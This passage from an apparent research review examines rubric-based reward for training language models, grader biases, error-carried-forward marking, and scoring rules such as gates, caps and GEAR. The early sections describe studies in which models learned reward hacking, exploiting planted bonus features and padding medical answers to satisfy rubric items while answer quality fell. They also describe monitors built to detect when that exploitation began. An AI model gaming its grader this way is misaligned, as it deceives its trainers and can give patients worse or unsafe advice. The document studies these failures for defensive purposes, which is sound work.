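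### Planting a bias on purpose

Real graders have many biases at once, so it is hard to prove that any one of them caused a model to learn the wrong behavior. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added known biases to the reward in CHERRL, a test environment described in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One grader scored each answer by the rubric. A second checked for a single irrelevant feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had it. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a particular format.

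Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to get the bonus, and the total reward kept rising while the ordinary rubric score stalled or fell. The exceptions were blessings on VerInstruct and the special format on HealthBench. They suggest that the model rarely produced those features by chance in these two runs, which would leave little for training to reinforce.

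In the six runs, exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It tended to begin earlier when the feature was at least as common in good answers as in bad ones at the start of training. On HealthBench, blessings were about equally common in both, and the model began to exploit them at step 68. Self-praise was less common in good answers, and exploitation began only at step 460. Six runs are few, but the pattern makes sense because training that rewards good answers also reinforces the features that tend to accompany them. Headings and standard warnings often appear in good medical answers, so by this logic a model would begin to exploit them early.

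The planted biases also reduced what the models gained from training:

| Training on HealthBench | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| Ordinary rubric reward | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for blessings | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

Two of the three biased runs still ended slightly above the untrained model, but they missed most of the gain from ordinary training. A rising test score therefore doesn't rule out reward hacking. On instruction following, all three biased runs scored below the untrained model's 31.7, at 23.7 to 27.3, whereas ordinary training raised the score to 33.3.

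The experiment shows that a biased grader is enough to make reward and answer quality diverge. Ordinary graders have subtler biases than a fixed bonus for one feature, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage they do. Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that compares early and late answers in the training logs. The better version identified when the exploitation began to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that checked each step in isolation missed three of the six cases.

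### When the grader is right and the answers still get worse

A better grader can't make up for something the rubric leaves out. To test for such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong grader to the untrained model on 500 questions. The three reference models judged the answers twice, with and without the rubric. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't.

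Without the rubric, the judges also rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

After training, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Each of the three judges preferred the untrained model overall.

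After training, the share of safety disclaimers the model supplied rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, and the share of required topics it mentioned rose from 35.0% to 58.4%. Specific claims, which are harder to satisfy, rose from 21.1% to 33.7%, while absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The easiest content improved most, but specific claims are weighted so heavily that they still account for nearly half the total gain.

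The fall in correctness may partly reflect the longer answers. The judges were told to base that rating on the number of errors, giving 5 points for one or two minor errors and 3 for three or four. An answer almost three times as long will usually contain more errors, even if each statement is as reliable as before. Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of this when they followed the same questions through training. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. The number may matter more to a patient than the proportion, since one wrong dose can do harm even if the rest of the answer is true.

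The judges were also instructed to score a response listing many items with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. This is a reasonable view of medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's style, so the 78.4% partly reflects the instructions. The preference was weaker on HealthBench, where the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on about 57% of the questions, excluding ties. Its overall rating there was 4.64, against 4.41 for the trained model.

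Overall quality fell less with the strong grader than with the weak one. According to GPT-5.4's ratings, it fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. A stronger grader is therefore worth using, even though it didn't prevent the decline in either field.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs. Only the grader-error result has support from models larger than 7 billion parameters, and no human experts compared the trained and untrained answers. The link between presence-based criteria and worse answers is a correlation. Training the same model on rubrics with different mixes of criteria would test directly whether those criteria make answers worse.

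*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) also reports that, early in training, a medical model produced long, repetitive or circular answers that triggered keyword matches. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) split rubric scores into separate dimensions of quality and found that some systematically fell as the total rose.

Training on a rubric can also shorten answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a health model's average answer shrank from 683 tokens to 425 after training on human-written rubrics, and to 364 after training on the paper's own criteria. *Health-SCORE* adds that a model can still take shortcuts in short answers, such as following a template.

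### A repeat that tests the cause

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) supplies some of what the Mahmoud study lacked. It covers two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with three training runs for each main result. It scores medical answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score on criteria written for each question. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that reflect a consensus among physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Neither set of criteria was used in training.

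After the smaller model was trained with a flat sum, its coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one case that called for an ambulance, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not get lost in a long text.

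DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both measures. It agrees with individual physicians almost as well as they agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale up to 1), but noticeably less well on whether the answer's level of detail suits the question. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro also preferred the untrained medical model in 66% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Paraphrases that kept the meaning changed the reward by about 1 point, so smaller changes mean little.

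| Edit | Change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item from the rubric without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the general topic | -0.4 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | -0.9 |

An answer could therefore lose its most important advice, gain one well-chosen term and end up with a higher score. This is stronger evidence about the mechanism than a correlation, because the researchers changed one thing at a time. It also fits the earlier finding that rubrics contain many specific claims and few criteria that only check for a topic.

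Mahmoud and colleagues blame criteria missing from the rubric, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* mostly blames the flat sum. The paper tested this by keeping the wording of the criteria but having the grader read the whole rubric and give a single rating. Appropriateness then ended at 36.7 instead of 26.0. Other changes had little effect, with answers that were 42% shorter scoring 27.1, and tripling the weight of critical criteria while removing the weight from formatting and duplicates giving 25.3.

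This is good evidence that adding up separate credits does harm. But the single rating recovered only about 11 of the 28 lost points, so adding up credits explains less than half of the fall. Missing criteria also seem to explain part of it. The unnecessary test drew no penalty because no criterion forbade it, which is the kind of gap Mahmoud and colleagues describe.

### The case that rubric training helps

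Gunjal and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on their medical and scientific rubrics and report relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, over the same model trained on a grader's direct ratings from 1 to 10 without a rubric. A relative gain of 31% would raise a score of 20 to 26.2.

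In their training runs on HealthBench questions, models trained on direct ratings scored 23.9%, those trained on ratings by comparison with a reference answer scored 31.7%, and those trained on rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9%. Access to a reference answer may therefore explain almost two thirds of the 12-point gain, and turning the reference into a rubric may explain the rest.

GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both in training and in the HealthBench test. Mahmoud and colleagues later used the same model as their weak grader and found that it often gave credit where stronger graders did not. The reported gain on HealthBench could therefore be too large, but grader error is unlikely to explain all of it. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to grade answers in training and GPT-4.1 to grade the HealthBench answers, the trained model's final score was still 29% above the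 untrained model's.

In both studies, rubric training raised HealthBench scores. The studies seem to conflict because Mahmoud and colleagues also asked judges without a rubric which answer was better. Most HealthBench criteria test whether an answer includes particular content, so a model that learns to include more will score well whether or not a reader would prefer the result.

The gain on GPQA-Diamond can't come from padding, because each question has a single correct option. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found gains there after training on science rubrics with a flat sum, from 41.1 to 44.7 for the smaller model and from 42.9 to 49.8 for the larger one. The test has only 198 questions, so the exact size of these gains is uncertain, but they suggest that rubric training can improve a model's scientific reasoning. A multiple-choice test can't show whether the same model has also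 begun to write long answers that make its advice hard to find. On MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test, training on medical rubrics with a flat sum left the smaller model 2.6 points worse and the larger one almost unchanged.

The scoring method also differed. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the grader read the whole rubric and gave one rating, and they describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle. The same kind of single rating limited the fall in appropriateness in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Some of the favorable results for rubrics therefore come from grading that didn't use a fixed weighted sum.

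Stopping early can preserve gains that further training with a weak grader would undo, since the reference scores peaked partway through training. It helps less when the rubric is faulty. In the *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* runs, appropriateness on a sample of 300 questions fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps, and a developer watching only the rubric score would have seen no reason to stop.

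The effect of flat-sum training also varied by subject. It lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing tasks. Two judges without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, almost always chose the trained model's writing. In science, however, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 1% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 90%. A verdict from one model without a rubric is therefore weak evidence about quality, at least outside medicine and writing.

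The reward seems to explain some of these differences. In medicine, naming a rubric item without discussing it earned about a third as much reward as adding real but unrequested content, while in writing and science it earned almost nothing. The science rubrics more often required a derivation, which a model can't fake by naming it. Even in science, relevant but unrequested material still raised the reward, so the answers became longer and less direct. It is unclear why writing improved, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* raises the possibility that a model works extra material into a story or essay, whereas it adds the material to the end of a medical answer.

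## How do examiners credit sound work that follows from an earlier error?

Under a rule called "error carried forward" or "follow-through", examiners credit a later step that follows correctly from the candidate's own earlier wrong result. Criterion 4 of the dosing rubric applies this rule by giving three points for picking the dose band that matches "the clearance found", even if that clearance is wrong. The long answer earns the three points because 100 mg matches its wrong clearance of 50.

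Examiners carry errors forward to avoid punishing one mistake several times. Suppose a calculation has five steps worth 20 points each, and every step uses the result of the one before. If examiners credit only correct numbers, a candidate who slips in the last step gets 80 points, while one who makes the same slip in the first step gets nothing, despite carrying out the other four steps correctly. With error carried forward, both get 80.

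If the slip is equally likely at every step, candidates who make exactly one slip average 40 points without the rule, and their scores range from 0 to 80 depending only on where it happened. Messick would call most of that spread construct-irrelevant variance. Rubrics that state the right value for every step are especially prone to it. Stated values help a grader catch errors, as the financial rubrics showed, but after a first error, candidates can lose points at each later value for the same error.

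### Method marks and accuracy marks

Mathematics mark schemes commonly divide credit into method marks and accuracy marks. A candidate earns a method mark by using a valid method, even if a slip makes the result wrong. An accuracy mark is for the right result, and it usually requires the method mark before it, so a lucky guess earns nothing. A follow-through mark is an accuracy mark for a result that follows correctly from the candidate's earlier value, even if that value is wrong.

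The dosing rubric has no true method mark. Criterion 2 rewards naming the Cockcroft-Gault formula, whereas a method mark would reward putting an age, a weight and a creatinine value in the right places in it. Examiners often infer a valid method from a correct result, so they might well have given the short answer, which gives 25 without naming a formula, the two points it loses under criterion 2.

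Issue 2/2022 of IHK's *Prüfungspraxis*, a newsletter that German chambers of industry and commerce publish for their vocational examiners, gives a simple example. The first part of a question asks for the sum of 27 and 25, and the second part asks the candidate to add 13 to the result. The right answers are 52 and 65, but a candidate writes 51 and 64. An examiner who only compared these with the answer key would mark both wrong. However, the addition in the second part is correct, and the newsletter says that another deduction would be hard to justify.

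The opposite case is a right result that doesn't follow from the work. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), human markers at University College London graded language models' answers to undergraduate physics problems. They gave full marks for valid alternative methods, but credited a final number only if sound reasoning supported it, so a correct value forced out of flawed steps got no credit.

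### When examiners withhold the credit

Examiners limit follow-through credit because some errors change what the later work shows about the candidate. If a slip turns a quadratic equation into a linear one, the candidate then solves an easier problem than everyone else. Full credit would reward the mistake, so examiners usually give less.

An absurd result is another reason to reduce credit. A candidate who finds a probability of 1.4 and carries it into the next part has missed a clear sign of an error. The IHK guidance allows a further deduction if the value is so implausible that the candidate should have noticed, or if the candidate works through the rest only in fragments.

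Examiners also distinguish slips from errors of principle. A candidate who adds two probabilities instead of multiplying them may do all the later arithmetic correctly, but the work no longer shows an understanding of probability. This limit is the hardest to apply because the distinction depends on what the candidate was thinking, and the same wrong number can come from a slip or a misunderstanding.

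### The dosing question with and without follow-through

The long answer's score depends heavily on how many times the rubric charges for its one mistake, the wrong creatinine:

| Follow-through applies to | Long answer (100 mg) | Short answer (50 mg) |
|---|---|---|
| No criterion | 10/20 (50%) | 12/20 (60%) |
| Criterion 4, the dose band | 13/20 (65%) | 12/20 (60%) |
| Criteria 4 and 5, the band and the final dose | 17/20 (85%) | 12/20 (60%) |

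The short answer's score never changes because it has no error to carry forward. The middle row shows the rubric as written. The long answer needs both its extra content and the follow-through credit on criterion 4 to score higher than the short one. Without follow-through, it would trail by two points, even with its headings and remarks about interactions.

In the last row, an answer that recommends double the right dose gets 85%. This is defensible as a judgement of method. The answer uses a suitable formula, its arithmetic and use of the dose bands are correct, and it loses three points for one miscopied number.

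None of the usual limits would lower that score. The wrong creatinine doesn't make the calculation easier, a clearance of 50 mL/min is believable for a man of 80, and miscopying a number is a slip. If a misplaced decimal point had made the creatinine 0.2 instead, the formula would give 3,600 / 14.4, or 250 mL/min. That is far too high for anyone that age, and an examiner could refuse to carry it forward. But a doctor reading the answer would probably notice 250 too. Under the plausibility limit, an answer can therefore lose credit for an error that someone is likely to catch and keep it despite one that could reach the patient.

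Applying the rule to criterion 3 as well would be a mistake. The formula does give 50 for a creatinine of 1.0, so the long answer would earn those three points too. It would then score 20/20 despite its original error, because no criterion covers whether it copied the blood test correctly. A rubric that uses follow-through needs at least one criterion on which the first error loses points.

Two errors can also cancel out. Imagine a third answer that resembles the long one and also finds a clearance of 50, but then reads the dose bands the wrong way round and recommends 50 mg. It fails criteria 3 and 4 and meets criterion 5 by accident, scoring 14/20. Under the rule that Donaldson and colleagues used for final values, it would lose the four points for the dose and score 10/20. With full follow-through, the answer that would give this patient twice the right dose scores 17, seven points more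 than the one with the correct dose.

That ranking makes sense in an examination. The third answer contains two mistakes and the long answer contains one, so the candidate who wrote the long answer may well do better on the next case. The examiner already knows the right dose, and no patient takes the drug. A person who asks a chatbot about a prescription doesn't know the right dose and receives only the final recommendation. Error carried forward measures how well someone worked after a mistake, so a high score under the rule doesn't show that the result is safe.

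The problem is worse if the score is used as a training reward. Under the rubric as written, recommending 100 mg earns three points more than sending the man to a pharmacist. With follow-through on both criteria, the gap grows to seven. A developer who wants to keep the diagnostic value of follow-through can record separately whether the final dose is right, or make other credit depend on the dose being right.

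### Follow-on errors in German examination law

In Germany the treatment of carried errors is partly a legal question, because examinations that control entry to a profession restrict the constitutional freedom to choose an occupation. According to Nagl (2026) in *SoK*, a survey of how people and models grade written legal answers, a later step counts as a follow-on error (*Folgefehler*) if its only fault comes from an earlier decision by the candidate. Penalising the same error again is impermissible double counting (*Doppelverwertung*), but the examiner judges how much a follow-on error still weighs. Nagl takes both points from administrative court rulings in Braunschweig (2018) and Lüneburg (2024) on the second state examination in law.

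The IHK guidance sounds less favourable to candidates. It says that examiners may deduct points for more than the first error, although many candidates believe otherwise. According to its reading of the case law, deducting points for a follow-on error isn't automatically a marking error, and examiners don't have to reward a correct procedure that produced a wrong result. But it would be arbitrary for them to deduct points for follow-on errors in every case.

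The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. In both situations where IHK considers a further deduction justified, the deduction penalizes a new fault, either overlooking an implausible value or giving only a sketchy continuation. The guidance doesn't limit deductions to those situations, though, so an examiner who followed it could probably go further than the Braunschweig ruling allows.

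IHK is firmer that examiners must read past an error. They must check whether the rest of the work continues consistently and correctly from it, rather than assume that everything afterwards is wrong, and a mark given without that check is defective. Merely comparing each result with an answer key would fail this requirement, because it would not show whether 64 follows from 51.

Legal answers pose a marking problem that is mostly absent in arithmetic, because an early decision can remove later questions. Nagl describes a case in which question A determines whether the candidate reaches question B. Suppose A is whether a client's claim is still in time, and B is whether the other party broke the contract. If a candidate concludes, with good arguments, that the claim is too late, B doesn't arise. Leaving it out should then neither earn nor lose points, unless the task also asks for an opinion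 on the remaining issues.

If the candidate is wrong about A, the examiner treats the consequences as follow-on errors and judges them against the candidate's own view of A. If the candidate discusses B anyway and makes a new mistake there, that mistake counts separately. The grader therefore has to record why B is missing, because "not met" and "not applicable" look identical in an answer that stops before B but call for different treatment.

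Even when the record is correct, the examiner still has to decide how to calculate the total. In Nagl's example, A is worth four points and B six. If the total stays at ten, a candidate who takes the defensible short path can earn at most 4/10, which penalises a permissible answer. Rescaling the total to four would give 100% for less than half of the expected work. Nagl concludes that the examiner must decide in advance how answers on different paths can earn comparable credit. A flat sum has no such rule because it uses the same denominator for every answer.

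Contradictory answers can also earn undeserved credit. Nagl warns that a model grader must not pick whichever path scores best. In the dosing case, an answer could give the clearance as 25 in one paragraph and 50 in the next, then recommend 100 mg. A careless grader would credit criterion 3 for the 25 and criterion 4 for the match between 50 and 100 mg. The added contradiction would raise the long answer's score from 13 to 16.

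### What the rule demands of a model grader

A follow-through criterion can't contain everything the grader needs, because the right value depends on an earlier result in the answer. The grader has to find that result, redo the step with it and compare the outcome with what the answer gives. This is easy for the two dose bands, but in a long derivation the grader is in effect solving a new problem for every wrong answer.

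The grader also needs more than two labels for a step, as three statements from the long answer show. "The dose depends on the kidneys" is true whatever the man's clearance is. "3,600 / 72 is 50" is valid as a step on its own because the arithmetic is correct, even though one of the numbers came from a mistake. "He should therefore take 100 mg" is wrong advice based on that mistake. A grader that can only answer "correct" or "incorrect" must either reject the sound arithmetic or approve the wrong dose.

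### The physics script

Two markers gave very different marks to one of the scripts that Donaldson and colleagues used to test model graders. The problem concerned an electric field between plates 0.15 m apart, but the handwritten solution used 0.16 m. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a small numerical error, carried it forward and gave 4 out of 5. The human marker gave 1 out of 5, reasoning that the wrong number invalidated both the field strength and the acceleration calculated from it.

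This case suggests that the mark scheme, or the markers' reading of it, left the treatment of carried errors open, more than it suggests an error by the model. The study measures models against human marks, but Donaldson and colleagues note that other human markers might have used different criteria. If the field is the voltage divided by the distance, as it is between parallel plates, the slip makes the field only about 6% too small. The German guidance on the sum of 27 and 25 would support a mark close to the model's.

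Their other handwritten scripts fit this explanation. They wrote some solutions without mistakes and built common misconceptions into others. On the flawless scripts, most of the models' marks were almost the same as the human marks on average, so reading the handwriting wasn't the main problem. The differences were much larger on the flawed scripts, and varied most in electromagnetism, where an early substitution affects many later numbers. Every model gave 7 out of 13, with the same marks for each part, to a relativity solution that left out a required transformation and showed no work for it. Because the solution stopped there, it had no error to carry forward and the marks had little reason to differ.

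Models that were better at solving the text-based problems also tended to make smaller errors when grading flawed scripts, with a correlation of -0.68. This is only suggestive, because it comes from a handful of models released by late 2025. But it is what we would expect if judging a carried error requires reworking the problem with the wrong number.

AI marking was sometimes harsher than human marking. On typed solutions, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave marks about 31 percentage points below the human ones on one question in electromagnetism and one in quantum mechanics. Donaldson and colleagues attribute such cases to heavier penalties for logical missteps, including wrongly set-up circuits and boundary conditions. These early errors affect all the work that follows, so the model plausibly deducted marks more than once for the same error, but the study doesn't break down the deductions in enough detail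 to confirm this.

### Double penalties in the grading of proofs

Work on mathematical proofs does mention double penalties by name. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts score 435 model-written proofs of competition problems on a scale of 0 to 7. They then built a grader from OpenAI's o3 that scores each proof five times, using a reference solution and a mark scheme. The median of the five scores differs from the experts' score by 0.93 points on average.

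This grader gave too much credit in 10.8% of cases and too little in 12.2%. Ma and colleagues inspected 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs were off by two points or more. The scores that were too low commonly came from counting a single flaw twice, penalising an early misstep in an otherwise correct proof, or requiring a justification for every small step. They don't report how often each happened.

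The high scores often had the opposite cause. The grader mistook a fatal error for a minor gap, for instance when a proof relied on an invalid reduction to a simpler case. The later steps of such a proof, however sound, prove the theorem only if the reduction holds, so follow-through can credit them only as partial progress. A grader of proofs therefore has to decide whether the rest of the proof depends on an early error, and this grader made mistakes in both directions. Its average bias was only 0.008 points because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled, so a small average bias is not evidence that a grader handles carried errors properly.

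A grader could penalize the same fault twice under one of the mark schemes that Ma and colleagues print. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote it for a 2025 problem from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. It has four checkpoints worth 1, 2, 2 and 2 points, and the last is for proving a lemma (an intermediate result). A separate list of deductions caps the score at 5 if the lemma is flawed. A proof that earns everything except the two points for the lemma already scores 5, so the cap changes nothing. But a grader that misread the cap as a two-point deduction would give it 3. Ma and colleagues don't report that this happened. The same risk exists wherever a rubric withholds credit for a fault and also deducts points for it, as many rubrics with negative weights do.

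### Legal answers

Nagl searched the literature up to 12 October 2026 and found no automatic grader of legal answers that had been tested on follow-on errors, although German law addresses them explicitly. The search wasn't exhaustive, and Nagl is developing such a grader, but the survey covers 19 evaluations from several countries, most of which compare only overall scores or verdicts on single criteria with those of human graders.

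A Polish study that Nagl reviews does show a model grader mishandling errors of principle. Models wrote three judgments for the qualifying examination of the public procurement appeals board. The examination committee failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. A model grader that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90. The study doesn't establish whether the grader overlooked the errors or credited work that followed consistently from them. Nobody tested whether an explicit rule for fundamental errors would have lowered the scores.

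Nagl proposes testing a grader by changing one early decision in a good answer and rewriting the later steps to be consistent with it. The score should then fall by no more than the examiner's rule for dependent steps allows. The test then adds a new error to one of the later steps to check that the grader finds it. In the short dosing answer, with follow-through on criteria 4 and 5, changing the creatinine to 1.0 and the dose to 100 mg should lower the score by exactly three points, for the clearance. If the altered answer also misreads the dose bands, it should lose more.

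## Can credit be made to depend on other criteria?

Under a flat sum, the long answer gets three points for choosing a dose that fits its wrong clearance and four more for advising a repeat blood test and mentioning interactions, even though it recommends twice the right dose. To withhold such points, a scoring rule has to make the credit for one criterion depend on another. The strictest rule sets the whole score to zero when something essential is wrong. Gentler rules cap the score or reduce only the credit for related criteria.

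### Gates that set the score to zero

Med Evidence Bench, the Chinese clinical benchmark that Zhao and colleagues published in November 2026, uses a gate to zero. For each open-ended case, physicians listed expected behaviours, which earn points, and safety-critical errors. An answer that makes any of those errors gets nothing for the case:

score = (points earned on cases without a safety-critical error) / (points available on all cases)

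The errors include changing a value from the lab report, misusing a threshold, leaving out a required calculation, treating a test that nobody did as a valid result, and giving advice that could cause harm. The long answer to the dosing question would fail at least twice, for changing the creatinine value and for the dose.

Suppose the dosing rubric had a gate on criterion 5, which requires the answer to recommend 50 mg. The long answer would score 0 and the short one would keep its 60%. But the version of the long answer that refers the man to a pharmacist would also score 0, because it recommends no dose. A gate on the error, such as "recommends more than 50 mg daily", would leave the referral answer at 50% and still score the dangerous answer 0.

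With a gate, one verdict can decide the whole score, so the grader has to be reliable on that verdict. Zhao and colleagues compared their model grader with three physicians on 1,296 verdicts from cases built on real laboratory reports. For safety-critical errors, the grader scored 0.906 on a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, while the individual physicians averaged 0.930. Safety-critical errors were the only one of the six kinds of criteria on which the grader did worse than the average physician. The margin of error for the grader's score runs from about 0.83 to 0.97, which includes the physicians' average, so the difference could be chance.

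*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) gives an answer zero if it fails any mandatory criterion, and these criteria cover things the answer must get right. The benchmark's 223 professional tasks test whether a model recognises what kind of problem it faces. In one, a job candidate cites a competing offer, and a good answer questions whether that offer is credible before proposing a salary. The best of 16 models met every mandatory criterion on 27.9% of tasks. Answers that scored zero still met roughly half of the other criteria, so simply adding up the criteria would have given substantial credit to polished work on the wrong problem.

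### Caps

Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, use a milder rule for most essential requirements. Their benchmark sets AI agents 100 tasks, each of which asks for a change to an existing software project, and scores the result against weighted criteria. The engineer who wrote the task marks some criteria as "blockers". If the code fails one, a cap limits the score, for example to 0.60:

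score = the smaller of (the weighted sum) and (the cap)

Fourteen of the tasks also have gates that set the score to zero if the agent breaks a condition that a project's maintainers would never compromise on, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched.

Vrdoljak and colleagues chose partial credit because a pass-or-fail score would hide differences between weaker models. Four of the seven models earned full credit on 1.0% to 3.8% of attempts, but their average scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%. The caps prevent an attempt that lacks something essential from getting a high total score by meeting the other criteria.

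Caps lowered the scores of 274 of the 3,495 attempts, and gates set another 80 to zero. A cap affects only attempts that would otherwise score above it, so one would expect stronger models to lose more. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked first, lost 3.7 points to caps and gates together, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 1.1, but Grok 4.6 ranked last and lost 2.9. Removing both rules would not have changed the ranking. Grading errors are also less of a concern here than in medicine, because programs check every criterion in 90 of the 100 tasks.

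In the dosing example, a cap of 60% for failing criterion 5 lowers the long, dangerous answer from 65% to 60%, which only ties it with the correct answer. A cap of 50% would put it below the correct answer but tie it with the referral to a pharmacist. The right cap depends on how much a correct but brief answer earns, which varies from question to question.

### Credit that shrinks when a prerequisite fails

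Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, use the term "false credit propagation" for cases where a criterion adds credit, or a penalty, even though the condition that would justify it is absent. Their method, GEAR, links pairs of criteria as parent and child. An answer that fails the parent keeps only part of the credit for the child. This share, called the retention factor, depends on the type of link. The examples come from the instructions for linking criteria.

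| Link | Retention factor | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | 0.6 | Suggests a muscle strain | Adds that warm compresses may help |
| Strong prerequisite | 0.2 | Explains that a potassium of 3.9 is normal | Concludes that low potassium is an unlikely cause |
| Activation | 0 | Mentions that the patient is pregnant | Recommends a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy |

An activation link is for a child that applies only in certain circumstances. If the circumstance is absent, the child counts for nothing.

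GEAR starts with the grader's score for each criterion, a number from 0 to 1, and multiplies it by one factor for each parent:

q(child) = p(child) x [q(parent) + (1 - q(parent)) x λ], with one bracket for each parent

Here p is the grader's score, q is the adjusted score and λ is the retention factor. The bracket equals 1 if the answer fully meets the parent and λ if it fails the parent completely. A program computes the adjusted scores, starting with the criteria that have no parents, then puts them into the usual weighted sum. If every retention factor is 1, the result is the flat sum.

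Suppose criterion 4 (the dose band) strongly requires criterion 3 (a clearance of 25), and criteria 6 and 7 (the repeat test and interactions) weakly require criterion 5 (50 mg). The long answer then earns:

criteria 1, 2 and 8: 2 + 2 + 2 = 6

criterion 4: 3 x 0.2 = 0.6

criteria 6 and 7: (2 + 2) x 0.6 = 2.4

total: 9 / 20, or 45%

The short answer meets both parent criteria and keeps its 60%. Uncertainty about whether an answer meets a parent criterion reduces credit less than failing it does. If the grader scored criterion 3 at 0.8, an answer that met criterion 4 would keep 0.8 + 0.2 x 0.2, or 84%, of criterion 4's credit.

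A reduction in credit can also pass down a chain of criteria. In the discussion of carried errors, one answer reached 50 mg only because two mistakes cancelled out. It scores 70% with these links because criterion 5 has no parent. If criterion 5 strongly required criterion 3, the answer would earn 0.8 points for the dose instead of 4. Criteria 6 and 7 would then keep 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%, of their credit, and the total would fall to 48%.

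The table applies each rule to the four answers from the earlier training example. All figures are percentages.

| Answer | Flat sum | Gate on criterion 5 | Cap of 0.60 | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, recommends 50 mg | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Long, recommends 100 mg | 65 | 0 | 60 | 45 |
| Long, refers the man to a pharmacist | 50 | 0 | 50 | 42 |
| Long, recommends 100 mg, no headings or interactions | 45 | 0 | 45 | 29 |

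The gate and GEAR both rank the correct answer first, but none of the rules scores the referral above the dangerous dose. GEAR can only reduce credit that an answer has earned. Ranking the dangerous dose last would require a penalty for recommending too much.

In training, the flat sum gave the dangerous answer an advantage of +1.26 and the correct one +0.63. GEAR changes these to +0.09 and +1.45, and the cap gives both answers +0.96. The gate has the strongest effect, giving the correct answer +1.73 and the other three -0.58 each, but it no longer distinguishes between those three. If all four answers had the wrong dose, the gate would score them all zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. Such ties can be common. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each rubric into a single all-or-nothing item, every answer in a set received the same reward in about two thirds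 of the sets.

### What the GEAR experiments found

Lv and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with the same rubrics and grader and changed only how they combined the verdicts. They compared GEAR with the flat sum and with hard gating, which uses the same links as GEAR but removes all of the child's credit when the parent fails. Hard gating here affects only the linked criteria, unlike a gate on the whole score. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The medical test uses 500 HealthBench conversations held out of training. On that test, the scores in the first, second and fourth rows vary by less than a point between training runs.

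| Reward used in training | HealthBench-500 | Writing | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 |
| Hard gating | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| GEAR with random links | 55.8 | 73.4 | 67.6 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 |

Random links did slightly worse than no links, so the gain doesn't come merely from giving less credit. The three main methods ranked in the same order on Llama-3.1-8B. With GPT-4.1 as the grader and HealthBench's official scoring method, the two models averaged 55.2 with the flat sum, 53.6 with hard gating and 61.5 with GEAR.

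HealthBench's official scoring method is a flat sum, so models trained with GEAR did better on a flat sum than models trained directly on one. This suggests that GEAR provides a better training signal. It is weaker evidence that the answers became safer or more accurate, because a wrong answer can still earn points for what it mentions. Human judges compared 250 pairs of answers and preferred GEAR's in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties, but they judged how well the answers fit the rubric, not whether an expert would find them correct.

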